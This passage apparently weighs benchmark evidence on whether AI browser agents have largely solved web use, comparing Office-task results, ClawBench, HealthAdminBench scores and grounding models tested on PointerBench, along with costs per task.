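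The main evidence that browser use is largely solved comes from the best models of late 2026, mostly run at maximum effort, working in Office at $0.17 to $2.90 per attempt. Results from look-up tasks on live sites also support this view, though the leading systems there include a good deal of software besides the model. The Office results are strong evidence that these models can operate controls by sight.

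The case against rests mainly on ClawBench. Its eight models are older than those in the office test, and the two tests have no model in common, so part of the difference between 98% on the office test and ClawBench's best score of 33% must come from the models. The agent that scored 33% was also expensive, at $7.51 per task, for tasks that took a person a median of about four and a half minutes.

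Newer models have trouble outside Office too. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as tied for the top score on HealthAdminBench, a set of browser tasks from a Stanford laboratory, with only 51.9% completed. Both used Browser Use's software, which is from the same family of tools that underlies the office test.

A separate grounding model would do little about most of the obstacles in ClawBench, because it can't pass a bot check, create an account or decide to press "Place order". Weaker general models can benefit more from help with grounding. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gained 62 points from GUI-Lens. The strongest models still miss very fine targets, such as a gap between two words, but every specialised model missed more of them on PointerBench.
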